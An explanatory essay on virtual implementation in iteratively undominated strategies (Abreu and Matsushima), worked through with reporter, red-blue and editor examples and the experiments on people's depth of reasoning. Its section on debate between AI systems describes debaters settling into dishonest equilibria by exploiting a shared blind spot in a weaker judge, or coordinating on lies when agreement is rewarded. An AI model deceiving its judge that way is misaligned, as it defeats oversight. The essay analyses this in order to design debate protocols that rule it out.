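# Virtual implementation with small fines and random outcomes, and what it could offer debate between AI systems

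## Implementation, unwanted equilibria and iterated dominance

Implementation theory is the branch of economics that designs rules for people who know something the designer does not. A government wants to build a highway only if its citizens value it enough, and an auctioneer wants to sell to whoever values the goods most, but only the citizens and potential buyers know these values, and they have interests of their own. Most economic theory takes an institution as given and predicts its outcomes. Maskin (2007), in his Nobel Prize lecture *Mechanism Design*, describes the reverse procedure of starting from a desired outcome and looking for an institution that would produce it.

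A recurring difficulty in the field is that the same rules can support both good and bad behaviour, each stable once people expect it. *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies* (Abreu and Matsushima, 1992) presents a way to eliminate the bad behaviour with small fines and a little randomness. Researchers who want AI systems to debate each other in front of a weaker judge face a version of the same difficulty.

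### Two reporters and an editor

An editor has to mark a claim as true or false but cannot check it herself. Two reporters, Ann and Ben, both know the answer. Each sends her one word, "true" or "false", without seeing the other's. If the words match, the editor prints that verdict and pays each reporter 1. If they differ, she prints nothing and pays nothing. For now, the reporters care only about the money.

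The *state* is whatever the reporters know and the editor does not: here, whether the claim is true. Her goal is a *social choice function*, a rule that assigns the wanted outcome to each possible state (print "true" if the claim is true, "false" if it is false). The *mechanism* is the set of words the reporters may send, together with the rule that turns each pair of words into a printed verdict and payments. Suppose the claim is in fact true. The payoffs are then as follows, Ann's first:

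| | Ben: "true" | Ben: "false" |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: "true"** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: "false"** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. It is an equilibrium for both reporters to tell the truth, but it is also one for both to lie, which pays them the same. In a third equilibrium, each reporter tosses a fair coin to choose what to report. Their reports then match half the time, and the editor prints a falsehood a quarter of the time.

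The scheme achieves *partial implementation*, which requires that in every state at least one equilibrium give the wanted outcome. It fails at *full implementation*, which requires this of every equilibrium. Nothing in the payoffs favours coordinating on the truth over coordinating on a lie, though *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (Serrano, 2003) notes that truth-telling is easy to learn and appealing as a focal point, the obvious thing for two strangers to coordinate on. A rumour that Ben has taken a bribe to lie is enough to make lying the sensible choice for Ann, even if Ben has taken nothing. If their two words match, the editor can't tell whether they are true.

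Changing the payments will not help her. Reporters who care only about money face the same game whether the claim is true or false, so the equilibria are the same in both states. Maskin proved a general version of this in 1977. If some mechanism fully implements a goal in Nash equilibrium, and the goal selects an outcome in one state, then it must also select that outcome in any other state where the outcome has not fallen relative to any alternative in anyone's ranking. Economists call this condition monotonicity. Reporters who care only about money have the same rankings in every state, so only a goal that selects the same outcomes whether the claim is true or false can satisfy it.

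Somebody therefore has to care about the answer. Let Ann, whose name goes on the story, lose 2 whenever the editor prints a wrong verdict, and leave everything else alone:

| | Ben: "true" | Ben: "false" |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: "true"** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: "false"** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

Both reporters lying is no longer an equilibrium, because Ann would rather say "true" and have nothing printed. The only equilibrium left is for both to tell the truth. If the claim is false, the table is the same with the words swapped, so the old mechanism fully implements the editor's goal once one reporter has this stake.

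*Virtual implementation* requires slightly less than exact implementation. In Abreu and Matsushima's definition, a social choice function is virtually implementable if, for every ε greater than zero, a mechanism exactly implements some function that lies within ε of it in every state. An editor content with this would accept rules that lead to the right verdict with probability 99.9 per cent in every equilibrium, provided that she could adjust them to reach 99.99 per cent. This small concession gains a surprising amount because, as Serrano explains, monotonicity becomes an extremely weak requirement once the designer may use random outcomes and settle for an approximation.

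### Deleting strategies round by round

One strategy *strictly dominates* another if it does better whatever the other players do. In the second table, "true" strictly dominates "false" for Ann because it earns her 1 instead of 0 if Ben is honest, and 0 instead of −1 if he lies. Ben's "false" is not dominated at first, because lying earns him 1 if Ann lies. But once Ann's "false" is eliminated, Ben earns 1 for telling the truth and 0 for lying, so his "false" is eliminated too.

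This is *iterated elimination* of strictly dominated strategies, and each pass is a *round*. The reporters' game takes two rounds. It would take three if there were a third reporter, Cara, whom the editor paid only for matching Ben, because Cara would have no reason to drop "false" until Ben had dropped it. The procedure is attractive to a designer because, if it leaves each player of a finite game with a single strategy, those strategies form the game's only Nash equilibrium, a theorem stated in *A Primer on Strategic Games* (Apt, 2011).

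A designer can seldom use the even simpler method of giving every agent a dominant strategy and stopping after one round. Serrano explains this with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. When there are three or more possible outcomes and the designer can rule out no preferences in advance, dominant strategies can implement essentially only goals that hand the decision to one agent. Repeating the deletion can make other goals possible. *Börgers's Open Question Resolved* (2025) proves that implementation in undominated strategies, without iteration, is necessarily dictatorial in the setting it studies, while iteration allows non-dictatorial goals as soon as there are three outcomes.

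In Maskin's teaching example, two rounds of eliminating dominated strategies lead to the desired outcome without any payments. An energy authority wants oil in state 1 and gas in state 2, but does not know which state holds. Alice chooses "top" or "bottom" and Bob chooses "left" or "right"; the four combinations yield oil (top left), coal (top right), nuclear power (bottom left) and gas (bottom right). In state 1, Bob prefers "left" whatever Alice does, and Alice, expecting this, picks "top", which yields oil. In state 2, Alice prefers "bottom" whatever Bob does, and Bob, expecting this, picks "right", which yields gas.

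Rationalizability is a closely related idea based on beliefs. A strategy is *rationalizable* if it is a best reply to some belief about the others, where that belief gives weight only to strategies that are themselves best replies to some such belief, and so on without end. In the first table, lying is rationalizable. Ann lies because she expects Ben to lie, and she expects this because she thinks he expects her to lie, and no step in this chain is irrational. *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination* (Wu, Xu and Yao, 2022) explains that Nash equilibrium requires a best reply to an accurate belief, while rationalizability requires only a best reply to some belief about strategies that have survived. In the second table, no belief justifies a lie by Ann, so no defensible belief justifies one by Ben.

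For two players in a finite game, the two approaches agree. Apt gives David Pearce's result that a strategy is never a best reply to any belief exactly when some strategy, possibly a randomised one, strictly dominates it. The result would fail if randomised strategies were excluded. Suppose that in the first table Ann alone had a third option, silence, which earned her a quarter whatever Ben did. Neither "true" nor "false" would dominate silence, since either might earn her nothing. Tossing a coin between them would dominate it, because that earns a half on average whatever Ben does. With more than two players, whether the approaches agree depends on whether a player may believe that the others' choices are correlated.

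*Weak dominance* is the looser relation in which one strategy never does worse than another and sometimes does better. If Ann's loss from a wrong verdict is cut to exactly 1, she gets 0 when both lie, the same as she would get by telling the truth while Ben lies. "True" still beats "false" if Ben is honest but only ties if he lies, so it is only weakly dominant, and both lying is an equilibrium again. A designer can still eliminate Ann's lie, but only by assuming that she avoids it even when she is certain that it would not lower her payoff. Apt describes whether rational players always avoid weakly dominated strategies as a more subtle question and does not pursue it.

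Weak dominance also makes the result depend on the order of deletion. Suppose the editor pays each reporter 1 unless both say "false", in which case she pays neither, and Ann has no stake in the verdict. For each reporter, "true" weakly dominates "false". If we delete Ann's "false" first, Ben earns 1 whatever he says, so his "false" is never deleted. If we start with Ben's, Ann's stays. If we delete both at once, only joint truth-telling remains. Deleting every weakly dominated strategy at once does not always work better, however. In another of Apt's examples, doing so leaves the game unsolved, while deleting just one of them first makes a solution possible.

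In a finite game, the order in which strictly dominated strategies are eliminated does not affect which strategies remain at the end. Apt credits this result to Gilboa, Kalai and Zemel and, independently, to Stegeman. A strategy that does worse than another against every opposing strategy still does worse after some opposing strategies are eliminated. If the strategy that dominated it has also been eliminated, whatever dominated that strategy dominates both. Order can matter with weak dominance, because the advantage may depend on a single opposing strategy and disappear if that strategy is eliminated first.

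Each round of the procedure requires more of the players. To drop her lie, Ann need only be rational and know her own payoffs. Ben must also know Ann's payoffs and that she is rational. Cara must also know Ben's payoffs, that he is rational, and that he knows these things about Ann. Game theorists usually assume all these levels at once and call this *common knowledge of rationality*, which means that everybody is rational, everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on.

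Even ordinary settings can require many levels of reasoning about how others reason. Wu and colleagues use the example of George Akerlof's market for used cars, in which good, middling and worthless cars are equally common and buyers, who value them at \$1,000, \$500 and nothing, cannot tell them apart. Buyers drop every bid above the average value of \$500. Owners of good cars want at least \$800, so they withdraw. Buyers then drop every bid above \$250. Owners of middling cars want at least \$400, so they withdraw too, leaving only the worthless cars. A buyer who doubts that the sellers reason at all has no grounds for dropping the bids between \$250 and \$500.

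Ben must also know roughly how large Ann's stake is. If she loses only a half from a wrong verdict, she is left with a half when both lie and nothing when she dissents, so the bad equilibrium returns. Her stake has to be larger than the whole prize for matching. Abreu and Matsushima contributed a mechanism that works with a much smaller stake.

### Integer games

Most earlier constructive proofs of full implementation, following Maskin, used what economists call an integer game. As *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima* (Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2022) describes it, each agent announces a whole number, and whoever announces the highest gets to name his favourite outcome. The numbers have no effect while the agents' reports fit the pattern of honest play, but they determine the outcome if the reports clash in certain ways.

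Suppose Ann and Ben reach that part of the rules and want different verdicts printed. If Ann says 10, Ben gains by saying 11, but then Ann would have done better to say 12. The same is true of any pair of numbers, so there is no equilibrium in which both name definite numbers. The designer can use this to prevent unwanted combinations of reports from being equilibria.

Economists distrusted the device because it removes bad equilibria by leaving Ann and Ben without a best reply. The theory then makes no prediction about what they would do, so the argument doesn't show that they would do anything the editor wants. Real people in that position would each name some number and somebody would win, but the outcome might be dreadful.

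Jackson (1992), in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies*, showed that such constructions, if unrestricted, can implement any goal in undominated strategies, given a basic condition on preferences. He attributed the strength of this result to "tail-chasing" constructions, in which the agent with the highest integer collects a reward. A game from Apt's primer has the same defect in its simplest form. Each player names a natural number and receives that number as payoff. Every strategy is strictly dominated by a higher one, so a player who deletes all dominated strategies has none left to play.

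Making the numbers finite does not solve the problem. In a *modulo game* the agents choose from a finite set, and the remainder of their sum decides who dictates the outcome. With two agents who each say 0 or 1, Ann might dictate if the sum is even and Ben if it is odd. No pair of definite choices is stable. But John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium once players may randomise, and this game has an unwanted one in which each agent chooses by tossing a coin and dictates half the time. Some earlier proofs avoided such equilibria by considering only non-random strategies, a restriction that Abreu and Matsushima called arbitrary. Since a finite mechanism always has an equilibrium, the designer has to make sure that all its equilibria are good, including those with random strategies.

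There was, however, a reason to use the integer game. Chen and colleagues cite an example of Jackson's in which a goal satisfies Maskin's monotonicity condition but no finite mechanism implements it once the agents may randomise. They prove that a finite mechanism can implement every monotonic social choice function, even with random play, but their result relies on lotteries and on monetary transfers off the equilibrium path. Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2025), in *Correlated equilibrium implementation*, still list the absence of integer and modulo games among the merits of their mechanism.

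### Debate between AI systems

Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisor cannot settle alone. Two AI systems argue for competing answers, a judge (a person or a weaker AI system) reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. Like the editor, the judge depends on parties who know more and want the reward. A proof that honest argument is an equilibrium of a particular debate protocol establishes only partial implementation, since it does not rule out dishonest equilibria. Training adapts each debater to the opponents it has met, and if there are several equilibria, the designer cannot choose which one training reaches. One debater's win is the other's loss, so the two gain no shared reward from telling matching lies. But dishonest equilibria are still possible, because if both debaters have learned to exploit the same blind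 spot in the judge, neither may gain by being the first to stop. And if the designer adds a reward for agreement, say to shorten debates, the debaters face the same payoffs as in Ann and Ben's first table. A designer would want rules that leave no bad equilibrium, because a judge who could recognise one from the transcript would hardly have needed the debate.

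## Abreu and Matsushima's case for small fines and random outcomes

In the reporters' game, Ann's lie is eliminated only if her stake in the verdict is larger than the whole prize for matching. Abreu and Matsushima avoid this problem by dividing the decision into small pieces. A fine far too small to outweigh anyone's stake in the whole decision can still outweigh what anyone could gain on one piece. Fining every lie on every piece would add up to a large sum again, so the designer fines only the first agent to depart from the truth.

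### Red and blue

The simplest example is a two-player game that Jacob Glazer and Robert Rosenthal used to argue against the mechanism. Sefton and Yavaş (1996), in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms*, tested a version of the game in the laboratory. Each player chooses red or blue without seeing the other's choice. If both choose red, each earns 480 points. If both choose blue, each earns 240, and if they differ, neither earns anything. Both matches are equilibria, but red is the obvious one, and players chose it 22 times out of 24 in a pilot session.

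The designer wants blue, even though it leaves both players worse off. This makes for a hard test because the players' interests align against hers.

She asks each player to submit a sequence of T choices, all at once, and matches the two sequences position by position. Each position is a *piece* of the original game and pays 1/T of the original prizes: 480/T for two reds, 240/T for two blues, and nothing for a mismatch. The player whose first red comes earlier in the sequence also pays a fine F. If both players' first reds come at the same position, both pay the fine, and a player who never chooses red doesn't pay it.

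Suppose F is greater than 480/T. Compare any sequence that starts with red to the same sequence with its first choice changed to blue.

- If the opponent starts with red, the red start earns 480/T on the first piece and costs the fine. The blue start earns nothing on that piece and avoids the fine altogether, since the opponent's red now comes first. Blue is better by F − 480/T.
- If the opponent starts with blue, the red start earns nothing on the first piece and costs the fine. The blue start earns 240/T, and at worst the player pays the same fine for a later red. Blue is better by at least 240/T.

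Blue does better either way, so every sequence that starts with red is strictly dominated and is deleted in the first round. In the second round, each player knows the other will start with blue. The earliest possible red is now in the second piece, and the same two comparisons rule out every sequence with red there. After T rounds, only the all-blue sequence is left.

There is no quicker route. Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002) use the same design with smaller prizes in *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction*, and they point out that the first round deletes only the sequences that start with red. Any sequence that starts with blue is the unique best reply to an opponent who starts with red and then makes the same choices. Each round therefore removes exactly half of the remaining sequences. With six pieces, the number of sequences falls from 64 to 32, and so on down to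 one.

With a fine of 90, the condition F > 480/T requires at least six pieces. The table below shows the case of six, where two reds pay 80 each and two blues pay 40. Each row starts with both players choosing blue for some number of pieces, then red for the rest.

| Blues before the first red | Each player earns | A player who alone adds one more blue earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 | 400 |
| 1 | 350 | 360 |
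| 2 | 310 | 320 |
| 3 | 270 | 280 |
| 4 | 230 | 240 |
| 5 | 190 | 200 |
| 6 (all blue) | 240 | – |

In the top row, both players choose red throughout and earn 480 points, less the fine of 90. Either could gain 10 points by choosing blue on the first piece, which would lose the 80 points for that match but avoid the fine. The same 10-point gain is available in every row except the bottom one, where a player who swapped one blue for red would lose 40 points and also pay the fine. With five pieces, a match on red would be worth 96 points, more than the fine, so two players who chose red throughout would have no reason to change.

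With 100 pieces, a match on red is worth 4.8 points, so a fine of 5 is enough. In theory, two players who would otherwise have earned 480 each end up with 240 because of a possible fine of 5 that neither pays. The designer can charge the fine at most once but can use it to deter red on every piece in turn. By the time a player considers piece 40, the earlier rounds have ruled out red on the first 39 pieces, so a red on piece 40 would make that player the first to depart. In practice, Sefton and Yavaş's subjects seldom reached all-blue.

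### Getting a truthful base report

The designer of the red-blue game knows she wants blue, so she can write it into the rules. An editor who wants the right verdict cannot, because she does not know which verdict is right. She needs something to compare the reports with, and it has to come from the agents.

Matsushima (2015), in *Implementation, Verification, and Detection*, divides the design into two tasks along these lines. The first is to ask agents for many announcements at once, select one set at random to determine the outcome, and fine the first agents to deviate from a reference point. The second is to make that reference point truthful. In the 1992 mechanism, the reference point consists of the agents' *base reports*, and the mechanism keeps them truthful by using the small probability of a wrong outcome that virtual implementation allows.

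Suppose that Ann and Ben now have a colleague, Cara, and that the editor can print "true", print "false" or print nothing. All three reporters would love to see "false" in print, since a debunking brings in readers whether or not it is right. Their preferences between the two duller outcomes depend on the facts. In dollars, each reporter values the outcomes like this:

| | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
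|---|---|---|
| **"False" printed** | 100 | 100 |
| **"True" printed** | 30 | 0 |
| **Nothing printed** | 0 | 30 |

When the claim is true, the editor wants the verdict "true" and all three reporters want "false", so a majority vote would produce "false". But the editor can ask Ann a question she has no reason to answer falsely. With a probability of 1 in 300, Ann's base report alone will decide the outcome. In that case, the editor prints "true" if she said "true" and nothing if she said "false", so she can't get the sensational verdict either way. If the claim is true, honesty gets Ann the outcome worth 30 instead of the one worth 0, and the same holds if the claim is false. An honest base report is therefore worth 30/300 of a dollar, or 10 cents, to her on average, whatever Ben and Cara do.

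A *dictator lottery* is a random outcome that one agent's report alone selects, set up so that the agent strictly gains by being truthful. Such a lottery must exist for every agent and every preference the agent might have. Banerjee and colleagues credit Abreu and Matsushima with proving that it does, and list two assumptions behind the proof. Different types of an agent must rank lotteries over the outcomes differently, and no agent may be indifferent among all the outcomes.

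The assumptions are enough because the lotteries can be built directly. An agent's profile is the list of its utilities for the outcomes, with the average subtracted and the result rescaled so that its squares sum to one. The lottery for a given report starts with equal chances for all outcomes and shifts them slightly in proportion to the reported profile. The agent's expected gain from a report is then proportional to the inner product of the true and reported profiles (the sum of their entry-by-entry products). With this scaling, the inner product is largest only when the two profiles are identical, so a truthful report is the unique best choice. If an agent were indifferent among all the outcomes, subtracting the average would leave a list of zeros, which cannot be rescaled.

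The designer learns more from how people compare lotteries than from how they compare plain outcomes. Two voters may both rank A above B and B above C, but one thinks B is nearly as good as A and the other thinks it is hardly better than C. If they had to choose between B and a coin toss between A and C, the first would take B and the second would take the toss.

### The full mechanism

This version of the mechanism uses monetary fines, with amounts chosen to keep the proof short. All n agents (at least three) know the state. Each sends one long message without seeing the others' messages. The message starts with a base report of the agent's own preferences, followed by T reports of the whole state, one for each piece.

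The outcome depends on two random draws.

- With a small probability ε, the designer picks one of the n agents at random and runs the dictator lottery that this agent's base report selects.
- Otherwise she picks one of the T pieces at random and reads only the reports for that piece. If at least n − 1 agents name the same state, she carries out the outcome she wants in that state. If they don't, she carries out some default fixed in advance.

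Payments depend on the whole set of messages, including the pieces the designer did not draw. Together, the base reports determine a reference state. If they contradict each other, the designer uses a reference state fixed in advance. She goes through the pieces in order until she finds one on which somebody named a different state. Everyone who did so on that piece pays F, and nobody pays F for later pieces. Each agent also pays a tiny charge c for every piece on which their report differs from the reference state.

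In the reporters' example, let ε be 1 per cent, so that each of the three faces the 1-in-300 chance described above. Let there be 1,250 pieces, a fine of 8 cents and a charge of a thousandth of a cent. Each piece then has a probability of 0.99/1,250, or about 0.08 per cent, of determining the verdict.

### Why only the truth survives

*Base reports.* A base report affects the agent who sends it in two ways. It selects the dictator lottery, and it can change the reference state and so the agent's own fine and charges. It has no effect on the outcome of any piece. Let g be the least that any agent of any type gains by truthfully selecting the dictator lottery instead of lying. A truthful base report then gains at least εg/n on average. The most it can cost the agent is one fine plus a charge on every piece, or F + Tc. Lying in the base report is therefore strictly dominated if

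εg/n > F + Tc.

For the reporters, the left side is 10 cents and the right side is 9.25 cents. One round of deletion removes all false base reports, whatever the agents believe about one another.

For piece 1, the reference state is now the true state. Suppose the claim is true and Ann is thinking of writing "false" on piece 1. Her alternative is to write "true" there and leave the rest of her message unchanged.

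If Ben and Cara have both written "true" on piece 1, they already make up the n − 1 agents needed, so Ann can't affect the verdict for that piece. If she lies, she is the first to depart and pays 8 cents plus the charge for piece 1. If she tells the truth, she avoids that charge and pays at most the same 8 cents, for a lie on a later piece. The charge is there for this case, because without it the two messages might tie.

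If Ben or Cara or both have written "false" on piece 1, somebody other than Ann is already among the first to depart. If she also writes "false", she pays the fine too. If she tells the truth on piece 1, she pays no fine, whatever she has written on later pieces, because the designer stops checking after the first piece with a departure. But her report can also affect the verdict. When just one of the others has lied, it decides piece 1. Having "false" rather than "true" in print is worth \$70 to her, but the piece has only a 0.08 per cent chance of counting, so her vote on it is worth about 5.5 cents, which is less than the 8-cent fine.

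The general condition for this second case is

F > (1 − ε)D/T,

where D is the largest difference in value that any agent could see between two outcomes. For the reporters D is \$100, and the right side is 7.92 cents. Telling the truth on piece 1 is then strictly better in both cases, and a second round deletes every message with a lie there.

*Piece 2 and after.* Once every surviving message is truthful on piece 1, piece 2 is the first place where anyone could lie. Both comparisons apply again unchanged, so the third round deletes lies on piece 2. The argument continues this way through all 1,250 pieces.

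Each agent is left with a single message, which is truthful throughout. If the claim is true, the editor prints "true" for certain, because the dictator lotteries happen to give the same result. If the claim is false, she prints "false" with probability 99 per cent and otherwise prints nothing. So when the claim is true, all three reporters vote for the right verdict to avoid losing 8 cents, even though each would have gained \$70 from the wrong one.

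The charge c makes each step a simple comparison of two messages, but the result does not depend on it. Suppose there is no charge and Ann has some belief about what Ben and Cara have written. Find the earliest piece on which she thinks one of them may have lied, and suppose she tells the truth on every piece up to and including that one. She gives up nothing on the earlier pieces, because she is sure that the other two are truthful and her vote makes no difference. On that piece, she saves 8 cents if one of them has lied, and gives up less than that in influence. If she believes that neither will ever lie, she should tell the truth throughout and pay nothing. A message with a lie on piece 1 is therefore not a best reply to any belief, and by Pearce's result some randomised strategy strictly dominates it. With three agents, this last step requires allowing Ann to believe that Ben's and Cara's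 messages are correlated.

### What the assumptions do

The mechanism needs three or more agents, so that someone who lies alone can't change the outcome of any piece. With two agents, the designer has no majority to follow when they disagree on a piece. One agent could then force the default outcome on every piece by lying on all of them, and would pay the fine only once. If the agent preferred the default, a small fine would not prevent this. The red-blue game works with two players because the designer already knows what she wants and because players who fail to match earn nothing.

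*The agents' preferences must differ between states.* The proof depends on the base reports, and a dictator lottery can't give someone a reason to report honestly if her preferences are the same in both states. So this mechanism, like Maskin's, doesn't work on the reporters in the original version of the editor's problem, who cared only about money. The agents no longer need to care as much, though. If Ann valued the right choice between "true" and nothing at 30 cents instead of \$30, an honest base report would be worth a tenth of a cent to her, and that would still be enough if the editor used a smaller fine and more pieces.

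*Expected utility.* An agent who maximises expected utility values a 0.08 per cent chance of something at exactly 0.08 per cent of its value, whatever else might happen. The proof uses this to limit what any one piece is worth and to treat the dictator lottery separately from the rest of the mechanism. Critics have long suspected that the design fails without this assumption. Matsushima calls the suspicion groundless and argues that preferences need only be locally linear, meaning roughly that they behave like expected utility for small changes in the probabilities. This is plausible for the pieces, because as long as a small enough change in probability always has a small enough effect on an agent's welfare, the designer can make each piece small enough for the fine to outweigh it. However, his 2015 mechanism drops the dictator lotteries, so it does not show that they would work equally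 well under this weaker assumption.

With a finite number of possible preferences, the smallest gain g from an honest base report is positive. If preferences could vary continuously, an agent could tell ever smaller lies and lose ever less by them, so any fixed fine would exceed the loss from some lies. The finite set of messages guarantees that deletion ends with at least one message left and that the order of deletion doesn't matter.

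Money is convenient for fines, but the designer can do without it. Kunimoto (2013), in *Robust Virtual Implementation with Almost Complete Information*, uses only lotteries and assumes that each agent has a better and a worse one. The agent strictly prefers the better lottery, and everybody else likes the worse one at least as much as the better one. The designer can give each agent's better lottery a small probability and fine the agent by replacing that lottery with the worse one. The condition on everybody else's preferences is there because, if Ann disliked the outcome of fining Ben, she would have a reason to lie early to protect him. If she departs first on piece 1, Ben escapes the fine he would have received for departing first on piece 2. Kunimoto calls the assumption "by no means innocuous".

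The dictator lottery is only one way to get a truthful reference. Matsushima mentions his earlier work, in which a very slight dislike of lying is enough. His 2015 paper instead uses facts that become known after the decision. In his example, each player in a row privately sees a number from 1 to 3, and everyone knows that neighbours' numbers always differ. The number next to the first player's will later become public. The first player doesn't know it when reporting, so any lie might match it and be exposed. The first player therefore tells the truth, and the second player's report can then be checked against that one in the same way, so verifying one number can be enough to get truthful reports from the whole row.

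### The theorem

Abreu and Matsushima consider a finite set of preference profiles. A social choice function assigns each profile a lottery over the alternatives. They prove that, with three or more players and very weak restrictions on the possible preferences, finite mechanisms can virtually implement any social choice function in iteratively undominated strategies.

Within the domain restrictions, the result covers any goal, even one that every agent dislikes, as in the red-blue game. It also covers goals that no mechanism could implement exactly in Nash equilibrium because they fail Maskin's monotonicity condition. The designer therefore doesn't need to look for goals that suit the agents.

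The result's distance from exact implementation depends on how one measures the distance between lotteries. Kunimoto adds up the absolute differences in each outcome's probability. By this measure, the editor who prints nothing 1 per cent of the time when she wanted "false" is at a distance of 0.02, since the probability of "false" has fallen by 0.01 and the probability of printing nothing has risen by 0.01. She can make the distance as small as she likes by reducing ε, but she can't set ε to zero, because then no honest base report would earn anything and the elimination couldn't start. *Exact Implementation* (Abreu and Matsushima, 1994) does reach the wanted outcome exactly, but it relies on weak instead of strict dominance.

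All this assumes that the agents know the state and the designer knows the list of possible states. According to Kunimoto and Serrano (2010), Abreu and Matsushima found that when agents have private information about each other's preferences, a goal must meet two further conditions before iterated elimination can implement it.

### Small fines need many pieces

A designer has to choose the numbers in a particular order. She first decides how much error to tolerate, which sets ε. This limits the fine, because F must be less than the εg/n that an honest base report earns. The fine then determines the number of pieces, because each must be worth less than F. Putting the two conditions together gives

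T > (1 − ε)nD/(εg).

For the reporters, the right side comes to 990, so the 1,250 pieces in the example are not far above what this proof requires. To reduce the error from 1 per cent to a tenth of a per cent, the editor needs a fine of less than 1 cent and about ten times as many pieces. The same is true if the reporters' interest in the facts is a tenth as strong. If the sensational verdict is worth ten times as much to them, she also needs about ten times as many pieces, but the limit on the fine doesn't change.

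The red-blue game needs no base reports, so it isolates the relation between the fine and the number of pieces. The following numbers of pieces are the smallest that satisfy F > 480/T.

| Fine | Pieces needed | Rounds of elimination |
|---|---|---|
| 481 | 1 | 1 |
| 90 | 6 | 6 |
| 50 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 97 | 97 |
| 1 | 481 | 481 |

At the top of the table, the designer doesn't need pieces, because a fine of more than 480 makes blue the dominant choice in the original game. A player can see this without thinking about the other player. Abreu and Matsushima's method replaces the large fine with a small one and a long chain of reasoning. This is worth the trouble mainly when the designer can't impose large fines, because the agents have little money or would refuse to take part.

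In the predicted play, nobody pays anything in either case, because only the first agent to depart from the reference pays the fine and no surviving message departs from it. The designer must still be able to collect F from an agent who departs, and the agents must believe that she would. But she doesn't need a budget for it, and truthful agents don't have to worry about losing money.

She also doesn't need to know the agents' preferences exactly. With six pieces and a fine of 90, the argument in the red-blue game works whenever the prize for two reds is below 540 points and the prize for two blues is positive. In the general mechanism, she needs an upper limit on D and a lower limit on g. If she is unsure of either, she can allow a margin of safety and add more pieces.

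### What the authors claim over earlier designs

Abreu and Matsushima present their result as an answer to a literature they regard as compromised by its reliance on integer and modulo games. Their mechanism has a finite list of messages, and its outcome doesn't depend on who names the highest number. Random strategies cause no trouble, because a strictly dominated message does worse than the alternative that dominates it against every mixture of the others' surviving messages, so a maximising agent would give it no probability. As a corollary, Abreu and Matsushima obtain virtual implementation in Nash equilibrium with random strategies included.

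The more important claim is that under iterated elimination, agents don't have to guess what the others will do. When a game has several Nash equilibria, the theory seldom explains how the agents would all come to expect the same one. With iterated elimination, Ann can start out believing that Ben and Cara will lie, as in the case of the rumoured bribe, but she will abandon that belief once she follows the argument. Katok and colleagues find the approach appealing because it makes the simple assumption that players avoid dominated strategies and that this is common knowledge.

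Having everyone report at once also avoids well-known puzzles that common knowledge of rationality creates in games where players move in turn. If Ben makes a move that no rational player would make, Ann can hardly go on assuming that he is rational, and it becomes unclear what she should expect next. Abreu and Matsushima (1992), in *A response to Glazer and Rosenthal*, reply to their critics that their mechanisms are simultaneous, so this situation can't arise. No one sees anyone else's report before sending their own.

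The number of levels that the common knowledge assumption has to cover grows with the number of pieces. For Ann to be truthful in her base report, she only needs to know what she wants. But the proof takes 1,251 rounds of elimination to reach the last of the editor's 1,250 pieces, and it relies throughout on a fine of 8 cents.

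## The objection that people will not reason so far, and the experiments that tested it

The editor has to count on Ann, Ben and Cara to follow all 1,251 rounds of the elimination. Glazer and Rosenthal (1992), in *A Note on Abreu-Matsushima Mechanisms*, accepted the theorem but doubted that people would behave as it predicts. In their example, the red-blue game, the designer wants blue but both players would be better off with red. Glazer and Rosenthal predicted, in a passage quoted by Sefton and Yavaş, that players would "abandon the logic of iterated dominance in favor of the focal point", which here is red.

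### What a fine of 5 changes

Suppose Ann and Ben play the red-blue game with 100 pieces and a fine of 5. If both choose red throughout, each earns 475 points. Ann would gain only a fifth of a point by starting with a blue. If she follows the argument to its end and submits 100 blues while Ben stays with red, none of their choices match and she earns nothing.

Suppose Ann expects Ben to choose either all red or all blue. All blue is then her best plan only if she puts the chance of his choosing it above about 66 per cent. In the original game, with one choice and no fine, the figure is about 67 per cent, so the fine hardly affects the choice between these two plans. It works through a long series of tiny advantages, and after the first blue, Ann has a reason to follow that series only as far as she expects Ben to follow it.

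Abreu and Matsushima replied that economists accept the logic of iterated dominance elsewhere, and that their mechanism avoids the paradoxes of games played in turns because agents report simultaneously. They added that agents who might not see the argument "can simply be educated about how the mechanism is solved" (quoted in Alon, Rudov and Yariv, 2021, *Dominance Solvability in Random Games*).

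The point about paradoxes supports the coherence of the assumption, but Glazer and Rosenthal doubted whether people satisfy it. Someone can also accept two or three rounds of elimination without accepting a hundred, since small doubts about the other player at each level can add up. The suggestion about education is more relevant, but it is a claim about behaviour, and neither side had data. Glazer and Rosenthal "would hesitate to give long odds" on the mechanism's success, while Abreu and Matsushima's "gut instinct" was that it would "not fare poorly".

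### Taking turns as a guide

A table of payoffs doesn't show the players where to start eliminating strategies. In *An Extensive Game as a Guide for Solving a Normal Game*, Glazer and Rubinstein (1996) imagine two people planning an evening out. One chooses the place and the other chooses which friend to bring. The second person prefers the same friend wherever they go, so elimination should begin with that choice, but the players have to notice this for themselves.

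Glazer and Rubinstein define a *guide* as a list of instructions for the elimination. Each instruction names a player and a set of that player's strategies to compare. The best strategy stays in and the others drop out. They prove that for any game and any guide, there is a game played in turns in which *backward induction* involves the same comparisons. Backward induction means working out the best final move, then the best move before it given that final move, and so on back to the start. If the person choosing the friend moves last, both players can see from the order of play that they should settle that choice first.

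Some games need a different guide in different states. In Maskin's energy game, elimination has to begin with Bob in state 1 and with Alice in state 2, so no single order works in both. In Abreu and Matsushima's mechanism, the order (base reports, then piece 1, then piece 2) is the same whatever the agents' preferences. According to Glazer and Rubinstein, this is why Glazer and Motty Perry could turn it into a sequential mechanism.

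In Glazer and Perry's version of the red-blue game, Ann makes her first choice, Ben sees it and makes his, and they continue to alternate. Whoever chooses red last pays the fine. Suppose there are ten pieces, two reds earn each player 20, two blues earn each 10, and the fine is 50. Ben makes the final choice. A red there would earn him at most 20 and cost him 50, so he chooses blue. Ann can foresee this. If she chose red on her last choice, it would not match Ben's and she would pay the fine, so she chooses blue too. The same reasoning then applies to the ninth piece, and so on back to the first.

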